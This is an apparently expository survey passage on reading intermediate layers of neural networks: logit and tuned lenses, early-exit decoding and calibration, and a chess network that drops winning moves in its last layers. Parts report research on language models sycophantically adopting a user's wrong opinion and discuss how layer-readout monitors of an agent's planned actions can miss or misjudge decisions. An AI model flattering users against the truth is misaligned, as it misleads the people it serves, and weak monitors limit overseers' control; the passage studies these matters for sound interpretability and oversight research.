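The depth at which a model settles on an answer is a poor warning of error. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models on eleven multiple-choice datasets, some in more than one version. Wrong answers settled later in 97% of the model-dataset combinations, but the correlation between depth and error was below 0.3 in 80% of them. The probability of the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether that answer was right or wrong. In two of the smaller models, the difference in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model did well, so depth may be more informative on tasks a model is good at.

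A model can also settle on an answer late because it favours a different one by default. On a sentiment task, Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, so a "negative" answer looks like a late revision even if nothing in the prompt was misleading. On ordinary text, later layers also replace most of the top predictions from early layers, so a revision between layers isn't by itself a sign that the prompt misled the model.

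### A layer at which multiple-choice answers settle

Prediction depth is measured separately for each question. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) asked whether a model has one layer at which its multiple-choice answers generally become fixed. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, using 100 four-option questions from each. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning.

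At each layer the logit lens ranks the four option letters. Let r̄_ℓ be the average rank at layer ℓ of the option that the model finally chooses, where 1 is the top and 4 the bottom. The hard decision layer is the one with the largest improvement:

ℓ_HDL = argmax_ℓ [ r̄_(ℓ−1) − r̄_ℓ ]

The results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
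|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Qwen's hard decision layer stayed the same across all four datasets, and so did Mistral's. On the graduate-level SuperGPQA, Granite's moved by one layer and Llama's moved from layer 18 to 23. Offering three or five options instead of four did not move the layer in Qwen or Llama. The paper also calls the layer invariant to fine-tuning. This was true in seven of eight comparisons, but fine-tuning moved Llama's layer on SuperGPQA from 23 back to 18.

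The name "hard decision layer" fits Qwen on CommonsenseQA, where the final choice had an average rank of 1.01 at layer 25, so 99 of the 100 questions already had their final answer on top. But for Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average rank at the hard decision layer was 1.97. At least 32 of the 100 questions therefore still had another option on top, and that minimum assumes each of them ranked its final choice last. The definition can't distinguish these cases, because any curve that improves has a steepest step, whether or not the answers are fixed after it.

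The choice of labels also affected accuracy. With letters, Qwen's accuracy was 70% after its hard decision layer, layer 25, and 72% at the end. With roman numerals, the hard decision layer was still 25, but accuracy was 57% after that layer and 77% at the end.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used the logit lens without correcting for representation drift, and they did not intervene on the network. Their data alone therefore can't rule out that the models choose an answer earlier and that layer 18 or 25 only converts it into a form the lens can decode.

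### A user's opinion that acts before the lens shows an answer

Patching experiments on two of the same models help settle the question. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user says they believe a wrong option. As a control, they left out the user's opinion and swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, which changed the correct letter but not the correct content.

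They ran the original question, copied the state at the last token into the altered run, and repeated this for each layer. If Δ is the score of the original letter minus that of the new one, the recovery at layer ℓ is

(Δ_patched(ℓ) − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. With swapped letters, recovery in Llama-3.1-8B was close to 0 through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, while in Mistral-7B it jumped at layer 18. Chen and colleagues count layers from 0 and *The Hard Decision Layer* counts from 1, so the two papers appear to identify the same layer in Llama and neighbouring layers in Mistral. The sudden change that the raw lens shows in these models is therefore real. Before it, the last position does not yet hold the letter in a form that determines the output.

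But with a wrong opinion in the prompt, recovery in Llama began to rise around layer 12. The lens still gave each option about 25% there, so the opinion was already influencing the answer about five layers before any reading showed a preference. The researchers traced this influence to a small set of early attention heads. On questions selected because the opinion changed Llama's answer, patching the four most influential heads reduced how often Llama adopted the user's answer from 100% to 13.5%.

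These heads seem to carry a pointer to the option the user named, not the answer itself. When the researchers moved such a head's output into an unrelated question, it raised the probability of the old wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the output of a later answer-writing head did. So the model is using the information at layer 12 but has not yet selected an answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, read Llama-3.1-8B with the logit lens and found that a strong preference for the correct option emerged at around layers 16 to 19, but never formed when the prompt included a wrong opinion. A monitor that waits for a right answer to turn into a wrong one would miss this. The researchers also changed the model's answers by patching layer 32, but this is the last layer, so the result reveals little about where the influence began. In *Overthinking the Truth*,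 by contrast, the middle layers did better than the output. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) offers an explanation for the missing preference. Restoring only the attention patterns of a few late heads from an unpersuaded run, without changing the content they copy, counteracted much of the persuasion. This suggests that these heads had simply copied a different option.

### Letter counts that a probe finds and the output lacks

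Late layers may also lose an answer when nothing in the prompt is misleading, as happens with winning moves in a chess network described later. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this is why language models miscount letters. They gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 prompts asking how often a letter occurs in a word, where the correct count was 1, 2 or 3. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts.

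Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers. The training and test data shared no words, so the probes could not have memorized the answers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The probes could also recover the count on prompts that the model got wrong.

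To find where it was lost, the researchers used the logit lens on about 100 wrongly answered prompts per model and tracked

Δ_p = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last layer's perceptron, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its perceptron. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last perceptron added about 7.5 points and the other late components added almost nothing. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components actively suppress the correct count. They found a similar pattern in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions.

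The probe results are good evidence that the count can be decoded, but the evidence for suppression is much weaker. Since the researchers tracked only wrong answers, the gap had to be positive by the last layer. It would grow in the same way if the late layers promoted a default such as "1" and the correct count had never led. The researchers also used the plain logit lens, which doesn't correct for drift, and the encoding often changes most sharply at the last layer.

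Their patching experiments do not show whether late components cause the wrong answers. The researchers copied states from a prompt into a version with a different word or letter, and kept only pairs in which the model favoured the correct count on the original prompt. The patches therefore tested cases where counting worked, while the lens readings came from cases where it failed. Patching one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B lowered the score of the correct count by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. But the researchers did not switch off the late components they blame for the errors and check whether the correct count then appeared. Halawi and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-J by switching off the heads that copy false labels.

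## Early-exit language models: how far intermediate confidence can be trusted

In most of these experiments the network ran to the end whatever the lens showed, so a wrong reading had no consequences. An early-exit language model acts on its readings. If the prediction at a middle layer looks confident enough, the system outputs that token and skips the remaining layers, which saves computation. When it trusts a reading too soon, the mistake goes into the text. Early exit is therefore a practical test of what confidence at a middle layer is worth. (Stopping the reasoning early is a different technique, which shortens what the model writes but still runs every layer.)

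### The exit rule and its confidence scores

Let p_i be the probabilities that a readout at layer i gives to the possible next tokens, c_i a confidence score between 0 and 1, and λ a threshold. The system checks the layers in order and outputs

argmax p_i at the first layer i where c_i ≥ λ

If no layer's score reaches the threshold, the model uses the last layer's prediction. In the six-layer example with the actions "read", "edit" and "ask", suppose the score is the probability of the top action. A threshold of 0.5 would end the run at layer 1 with "read", although the full network's top action is "edit". With a threshold of 0.6, all six layers would run.

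Besides the top probability, common scores are the margin between the two most probable tokens and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. All three require a full set of token probabilities, which takes a lot of computation to produce at every layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compared the margin with two scores that need less computation. One was the similarity between the states at successive layers, which should be high once the state has settled. The other came from a small classifier trained to predict whether a layer's prediction agrees with the final layer's. The margin allowed the earliest exits in nearly all the tests, while the similarity score often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token.

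Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, found that in a small Qwen model, the similarity between adjacent layers had a rank correlation of only −0.12 to +0.11 with whether the early token was acceptable. A state that has stopped changing is thus poor evidence that the model has settled on a token. The top probability, the margin and the entropy performed within about two percentage points of one another in that study. But Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, found that entropy was the best of the three at separating right from wrong early predictions in six Pythia models.

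### How CALM sets its threshold

Schuster and colleagues wanted a threshold that came with a guarantee about whole outputs. Their system, CALM, uses a T5 model whose decoder, the part that writes the output, has eight layers. They trained it to predict the next token from every layer. The user chooses a tolerance δ and an error rate ε, and CALM looks for the lowest threshold for which

P( E[D(Y_early, Y_full)] ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

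Y_early and Y_full are the outputs with and without early exits, D measures how much two texts differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and E is the average over prompts. The outer probability is over the random choice of calibration prompts.

The search starts at a high threshold and moves down in small steps. At each step, CALM runs n calibration prompts and measures their average difference Ê. If Ê is below δ, it computes

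p = exp(−2n (δ − Ê)²)

which limits how likely such a low average would be if the true one were above δ. If p is at most ε, the threshold passes and CALM tries a lower one. At the first failure, it keeps the last threshold that passed. With 500 prompts, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, a measured difference of 0.04 gives p = 0.03 and passes. A difference of 0.06 gives p = 0.20 and fails, because 500 prompts are too few to be sure that the true average is below 0.10. (In their experiments, the researchers used a somewhat tighter formula.)

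At δ = 0.10, CALM with the margin score used an average of 5.7 of the eight layers for summaries, 3.4 for translations and 1.7 for short answers. CALM's guarantee covers the average over prompts like those used for calibration, so a single output can still be far from the full model's.

The researchers also tested an "oracle" that is given the last layer's prediction and exits at the first layer with the same prediction. On summaries, it needed only 1.5 layers per token and lost almost no quality. But the oracle can exit before the prediction depth. In the six-layer example, it would exit at layer 2, although the prediction depth is layer 5.

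Later models seem to offer much less room for early exits. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) let an oracle exit once a layer's token scores were similar enough to the final ones, and allowed accuracy to fall by up to five points. On MMLU, the oracle skipped 4.7% of the layers in Llama2-7B, 0.2% in Llama3-8B and 0.1% in Qwen3-8B, but 7.3% in GPT-OSS-20B. These figures probably understate how early the models form their predictions, because the researchers applied the final unembedding to the middle layers without correcting for representation drift. Using a trained readout halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, Kaplan found that 69% of the tokens predicted there were ones the full model might plausibly have chosen.

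### Calibration and its two targets

A readout is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort n predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, acc_m the share of them that are right and conf_m their average confidence.

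"Right" can mean that the early prediction agrees with the last layer or that it is the correct answer. Suppose a readout at layer 12 makes 100 predictions, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Predictions | Agree with last layer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 20 (50%) |

The readout's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 when measured against the last layer's predictions, but 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16 when measured against the correct answers. Its confidence therefore differs from its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, even though it matches how often the readout agrees with the last layer.

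An agent can settle on a bad action, so detecting that it has settled requires checking whether an intermediate prediction agrees with the full model's, rather than whether it is correct. Correctness matters when the goal is accurate output. CALM offers one guarantee for agreement and another for correctness. Valade sets a separate threshold for each exit based on that exit's agreement with the full model.

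Matching the last layer's answer and giving the correct answer can conflict. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier with four exits, and early exiting was slightly more accurate (71.8%) than an oracle that always matched the last layer (71.6%). Some images must have had the right label at a middle layer and the wrong one at the end. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*. False examples in a prompt reduce accuracy mostly in late layers, as in GPT-J, so they deliberately depart from the full model's answer by exiting before those layers.

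Confidence calibrated for correctness is also a poor guide to whether an answer will still change. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image that no layer can classify correctly. A calibrated readout has low confidence at every exit, so the network runs all its layers and still gets the image wrong. An observer who took low confidence to mean "undecided" would be mistaken if the network had predicted the same wrong label since layer 3.

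A low ECE doesn't make a readout informative either. If an agent chooses "edit" in 60% of runs, a readout that always predicts "edit" with 60% confidence has an ECE of 0 against the agent's choices, but it can't distinguish the runs where the agent chooses "edit" from the runs where it doesn't.

### Overconfident early layers

Mofakhami and colleagues show how a premature exit happens. They attached a classifier to every layer of a vision transformer and gave it a simple picture of a snake. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the network stopped at layer 5, the first layer whose confidence exceeded the threshold, and mislabeled the picture.

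The snake example is only an illustration, and the paper's broader measurements don't show that calibration is worst in early layers. In an eight-layer classifier on CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.062 at the first layer to 0.139 at the last, even as accuracy improved. In a 12-layer vision transformer on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.051 to 0.299. The paper also reports average results on the ImageNet test set for a transformer with the same pretrained base as the one in the snake example. That model was underconfident in its early layers and became overconfident only after layer 9.

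For language models, the evidence against early layers is stronger. Wynn and colleagues studied four 32-layer Llama models on eight classification tasks, using the probability of the top label as the confidence. In the first half of the network, the models were often confident in wrong answers, so no confidence threshold could preserve accuracy if exits were allowed from every layer. The researchers therefore allowed exits only from layer 16 onward. They chose the halfway point because it worked in their tests, and they warn that other applications may need a different one.

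It is unclear how much of this overconfidence comes from the network and how much from the readout. Wynn and colleagues read the middle layers through the model's own unembedding, which is trained to decode last-layer states. In Valade's tests on Pythia, exit heads that started as copies of the final unembedding tended to stay overconfident even when they were wrong. Heads trained from random starting values to imitate the model's output were less certain when wrong, and soon predicted better too.

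*Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) measured overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all token scores by a number T before they become probabilities. A fitted T above 1 means that the readout was overconfident. In models trained to run at one fixed depth, T was between 1.38 and 1.63 wherever the researchers cut the network short, and about 1.0 at full depth. At T = 1.5, a 90% reading between two options should be 81%. In models trained at varying depths, T stayed near 1 at every depth. This suggests that a readout is overconfident largely because it was not trained for the layer where it is used.

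### Languages in which a middle layer does better

The last layer isn't always the best calibrated. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. At the last layer, LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages. Calibration in English improved all the way to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best in late-middle layers, from about layer 24 of 32, and then worsened. The researchers suspect that training mostly on English shapes the last layers at the expense of other languages.

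Zhou and colleagues took the model's final answer, looked up the probability that layer 24 had assigned to it, and compared this with how often the final answer was correct. An early-exit system deciding whether to stop at layer 24 couldn't do this, because it wouldn't yet know the final answer. The result shows that late-middle layers hold useful information about whether the final answer is correct. It doesn't show that those layers' own top predictions should be trusted more, so it doesn't contradict the overconfidence that Wynn and colleagues found.

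Calibration may also improve partly because the confidence scores become less informative. On Bengali maths problems, where LLaMA3 was right only 18% of the time, one confidence score had an ECE of 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. But a readout that gave every answer a confidence of 18% would have an ECE of zero, even though it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC can check for this by measuring how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Using the single layer with the best average calibration raised AUC from 0.64 to 0.71 for LLaMA3 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.67 for Aya, a multilingual model.

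*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with probes trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. The probes were usually best calibrated between layers 16 and 24, and their calibration often worsened towards the final layers.

### Every token from layer 12

Kaplan tested what happens when a 24-layer model relies entirely on a middle layer to choose tokens. Kaplan trained a readout at layer 12, built like a tuned lens, to reproduce the tokens that the full model chose. The system then took every token from this readout and never used the upper half of the network to choose one.

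The text stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens. Its perplexity was 178, compared with 1.70 for the unmodified model.

The readout had looked usable when its tokens were judged one at a time. Kaplan counted an early token as acceptable if it was in the full model's nucleus, the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. About 70% of tokens passed. But this test used text that the full model had written, so every prediction started from a sound context. When the system generates its own text, each bad token becomes part of the input for the next one. The readout was not trained on such text and makes more mistakes on it, which degrades the context further. Even without this feedback, the chance of eight acceptable tokens in a row would be only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, if errors were independent.

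Kaplan tested this explanation by retraining the readout on 2,494 positions from the system's own degenerate text, using the full model's choices there as targets. Perplexity fell from 178 to 16.0, so unfamiliar context was a large part of the problem, but the coherent stretch grew only from eight tokens to nine. Kaplan concludes that the failure is structural, although one round of retraining on so few positions can't show how much repeated rounds would help.

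Skipping layers causes a second problem. Later tokens draw on the states of earlier ones at every layer, but a token produced at layer 12 has no states above that layer. The system has to fill them in from the layer-12 state, and Kaplan's later measurements indicate that errors in these substitutes also build up over long outputs. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the missing states rather than bad predictions. Filling in the missing states did almost no harm in the CALM oracle test, but CALM's developers had trained the network for early exits, and the oracle always chose the right token.

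The readout's confidence does help to identify the tokens that need the upper layers. Running the full network on a fixed schedule, such as every second or fourth token, gave a perplexity of 14.4 with half the full computation. Running it only when the readout's confidence was low gave a perplexity of 3.2 with the same amount of computation.

### Sums that come out wrong in fluent text

Even with a threshold, serious errors can occur despite a high average. Kaplan gave three larger models 60 arithmetic word problems and allowed exits halfway through the network. The table shows how many they solved.

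| Model | Full network | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

On arithmetic, about 87% of Qwen2.5-7B's early tokens were acceptable, the highest share among seven kinds of text. But at the threshold of 0.7, the model failed 48 of 60 problems, and its output's perplexity of 3.55 gave little indication of this. When asked about a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, it began with a plausible explanation and then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that isn't in the question.

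A solution runs to about 200 tokens, of which perhaps five state the answer, so errors in those five hardly change an average over all 200. The acceptance test is also loosest just before a number, where the full model may assign substantial probability to several digits.

An agent's output has the same structure. In a 300-token message that ends in a command to delete a file, only the command and the file name matter. A lens that agrees with the last layer on 95% of tokens could still be wrong about most commands.

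### What "90% confident at layer 12" tells a monitor

A monitor that only reads the network avoids the feedback problem because the full model still generates every token, but it shares the readout's other weaknesses. By itself, a reading of 90% means only that the readout's formula gave one token a probability of 0.9. Wynn and colleagues also didn't allow exits in the first half of the layers, which includes layer 12 in a 32-layer model.

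How often an intermediate-layer prediction agrees with the full model depends heavily on the text. Kaplan looked for the lowest confidence threshold at which 90% of the tokens taken early from layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B were acceptable. The threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic, 0.70 for customer service, 0.93 for Python code and 0.98 for explanations in Chinese. On the Python and Chinese texts, fewer than 90% of the tokens with at least 90% confidence were acceptable on average.

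A monitor therefore has to recalibrate the readings on the agent it watches. Mofakhami and colleagues describe a simple method that sorts each layer's held-out predictions into bins by confidence, then replaces the stated confidence with the share of predictions in that bin that were right. For detecting a decision, a prediction should count as right if the last layer chose the same action. Suppose 200 held-out readings at layer 12 had a confidence near 90%, and 150 of them matched the last layer's choice. The monitor should then report 75%, which adds no information if the agent chooses that action 75% of the time anyway.

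The held-out readings should come from the positions where the agent names its action, since an average over all tokens mostly reflects easy words. They should also come from runs not used to train the readout, because neighbouring tokens in a run are too similar for some to fairly test a readout trained on the others. Kaplan's results depended heavily on the training text. A readout trained only on prose produced acceptable tokens 66% of the time on prose and 17% on code, while one trained on prose, code and extracted facts together came within about three points of each readout trained on a single type of text.

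Rare cases need to be checked separately. Wynn and colleagues set a threshold that limited the average harm over a mix of prompts with true and false examples. On the prompts with false examples, the harm could still exceed the limit, even with the more cautious of their two methods. Likewise, a monitor calibrated on ordinary runs may be badly wrong on the few it is meant to catch, in which an agent changes its plan. With 100 recorded changes of plan, an estimated agreement rate of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. With ten, the standard error would be over 9 points.

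After this recalibration, "90% confident at layer 12" means that in about nine of ten similar cases, the last layer will choose the same token at this position. As in the locked-file example, the readout may be predicting a choice the network has not yet made. If the agent still has reasoning to write before it acts, the monitor would have to be calibrated against the action the agent eventually takes.

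## A chess network that finds the winning move and then drops it

Chess puzzles make it easier to check whether a network had the right answer at a middle layer and lost it later. Each puzzle has one known winning move, and a chess network can choose its move in a single forward pass, without written reasoning, so a layer readout covers the whole decision. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied such a readout to Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program built on a neural network. They found thousands of positions in which a middle layer ranks the winning move first but the full network chooses another.

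### Leela's policy network

Leela normally combines its network with a search that tries out moves and replies, but most of the experiments below use the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each square can draw information from every other square.

After the last layer, the policy head scores every legal move, using the states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In training, the policy head learns to predict how often the search will try each move, so its output is a quick estimate of the search's result.

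### Evidence that the network looks ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela chooses moves only by recognizing patterns on the current board or also represents what happens next. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess site Lichess, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller version of it doesn't. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's follow-up to the opponent's reply.

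They first used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network. They then copied the state of one square from the changed board into a run on the original board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning first move, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

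The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing the one weight between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

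Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

The patching and attention experiments show that Leela uses information about the third move, which the probe alone could not show. But the puzzles are unusual because in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

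Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found that look-ahead in this network depends heavily on the type of puzzle. A probe could still recover a little information about the seventh move. In puzzles with two promising lines of play, disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents several candidate moves at once. If so, the leading move at a middle layer may be only one of them.

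### A logit lens that can play chess

The usual logit lens jumps from a middle layer to the final normalization. This doesn't work directly on Leela, which normalizes the residual stream after every addition:

h′_ℓ = LayerNorm(α h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)))

h_ℓ = LayerNorm(α h′_ℓ + Perceptron_ℓ(h′_ℓ))

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. To read layer k, Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and perceptron outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the later normalizations, including their learned scales. They then pass all 64 squares through the policy head.

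The lens has no trained parts. A tuned lens learns to match the final output, so it would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to find.

To check that the readings were meaningful, the researchers had each layer's policy play chess. Every pair of players met in 400 games, and each player always chose the move it rated most probable. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so the readout at layer 14 is the full network.

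| Readout | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Full network | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 10, and then climbs steeply. The last layer alone adds about 600 rating points, enough that the stronger player should score about 97% against the weaker one. The policies also played as bots on Lichess, with similar results. In rapid games, layer 13 reached a rating of 1637 and the full network reached 2237.

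The readings are therefore not noise. But a rating of 1082 at layer 10 could mean either that the layer contains little information about good moves or that the lens decodes that information badly, and a tournament can't show which.

### Preferences change order without getting sharper

Sandmann and colleagues also compared each layer's ranking of the moves with the final ranking, using 10,000 positions from games between chess programs. Their measure, Kendall's τ, takes every pair of moves and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

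τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Its typical value stayed near zero through the middle layers and did not rise sharply until about layer 12.

The entropy of the move probabilities stayed roughly constant across layers. The middle layers are typically about as confident as the last layer, but in different moves, so a middle layer's confidence is a poor sign that its top-ranked move will be the final choice. If an early choice were gradually strengthened, entropy would fall while the ranking of moves stayed much the same. Positions vary widely, however, and in some the final choice already has a high probability in the early layers.

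### The forgotten puzzles

The full network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an earlier layer solves it and the full network doesn't. GPT-J also lost correct answers in its late layers, but only when its prompt contained false examples, whereas a chess puzzle contains no wrong answer for the network to copy.

To study this more closely, the researchers searched the Lichess puzzles for harder cases, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. The winning first move had to be the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the final layer. After that move was played, the full network also had to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%. This left 8,648 positions.

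Of these, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The filters favour sacrifices, so the general set gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved puzzles. Among the 8,648 puzzles, the winning move is a check in 76.9% of cases and a capture in 77.9%. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. This appears to contradict the policy head, but the researchers made the comparison by playing each move and running the network again on the resulting board. On the original board, the value head's estimates average 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the correct move, the estimated chance of a win averages 75.6%. So the network usually rates the position as winning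 once the correct move has been played, which doesn't show that it had identified the win when it chose its move.

The training goal doesn't explain the errors either. On these puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to favour that move.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network drops the winning move at the last step. The move still ranks first after the last layer's attention, so only the last perceptron can have displaced it.

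### One position, layer by layer

In one puzzle, the player can capture a piece on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate in two. The table shows the probability of this move and three others, in percent.

| Readout | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
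| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Full network | 5.8 | 0.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 |

The winning capture ranks first at every layer from 0 to 13, but the full network ranks moving the queen back to c8 higher. When applied to the position after each legal move, the value head estimates a 99.8% chance of winning after the capture and at least a 98.9% chance of losing after any other move.

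At layer 0, three other queen captures, all of them losing, share another 52% of the probability. This suggests a general preference for captures, so the winning move's lead there is probably not the result of looking ahead. At layer 12, the winning capture rises from 60% to 88% while the three losing ones fall from 30% to 6% combined, so this layer seems to do something more specific than favor captures. It also contains the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified. Setting that head's one look-ahead weight to zero reduces the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead still influences the output after the move has lost its lead.

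### Steering against safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used hand-written scores from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, for features such as the safety of the king. If c(s) is the score of position s and π_ℓ(m) the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, then

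Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

is the average change in the score when moves follow that layer's probabilities. In the late layers, the moves increasingly protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The preference for attacking moves declines.

The researchers then steered the network the other way. For each feature and layer, they calculated the direction in the activations that would most increase the full network's preference for that feature, and averaged it over 10,000 ordinary positions. They added or subtracted this direction at all 64 squares. The best setting weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. It shifted the activations after layer 13 by half the length of a typical activation vector.

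The researchers chose this setting using the general puzzles. With it, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles in the larger collection. On general puzzles that weren't used to choose the steering strength, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Steering in random directions helped far less. Across all 10,000 general puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions with steering but lost 129.

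Steering may work by promoting captures and checks, which are usually right in puzzles, without changing how the network treats risk. Sandmann and colleagues tested 31 features, and those more closely tied to captures and checks tended to work better, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. Steering with the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts, so promoting captures and checks is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers don't describe how the late layers implement a preference for safety, and Stockfish's scores may not match any quantity that Leela represents.

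### How many of the hits were solutions?

A puzzle counts as forgotten if even one earlier layer ranks the right move first. With 14 layers, some of these hits will be luck. If each layer independently had a 5% chance of ranking the right move first, about half of all puzzles would get at least one hit. Neighbouring layers rank moves similarly, so the true effect would be smaller. But the winning moves are nearly always captures, checks or sacrifices, and the early layers favour aggressive moves, so they can rank the right move first just because it is aggressive.

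An error in the lens is a less likely explanation for most cases. The set of forgotten puzzles stayed nearly the same when the lens kept the constant shifts in the later normalizations, which it normally removes. Forgotten puzzles also occur with four other Leela networks. Still, the last perceptron's output is far larger than those of earlier layers, and any reading taken before it describes an unfinished state. The top-ranked move at that point may never have been close to becoming the output.

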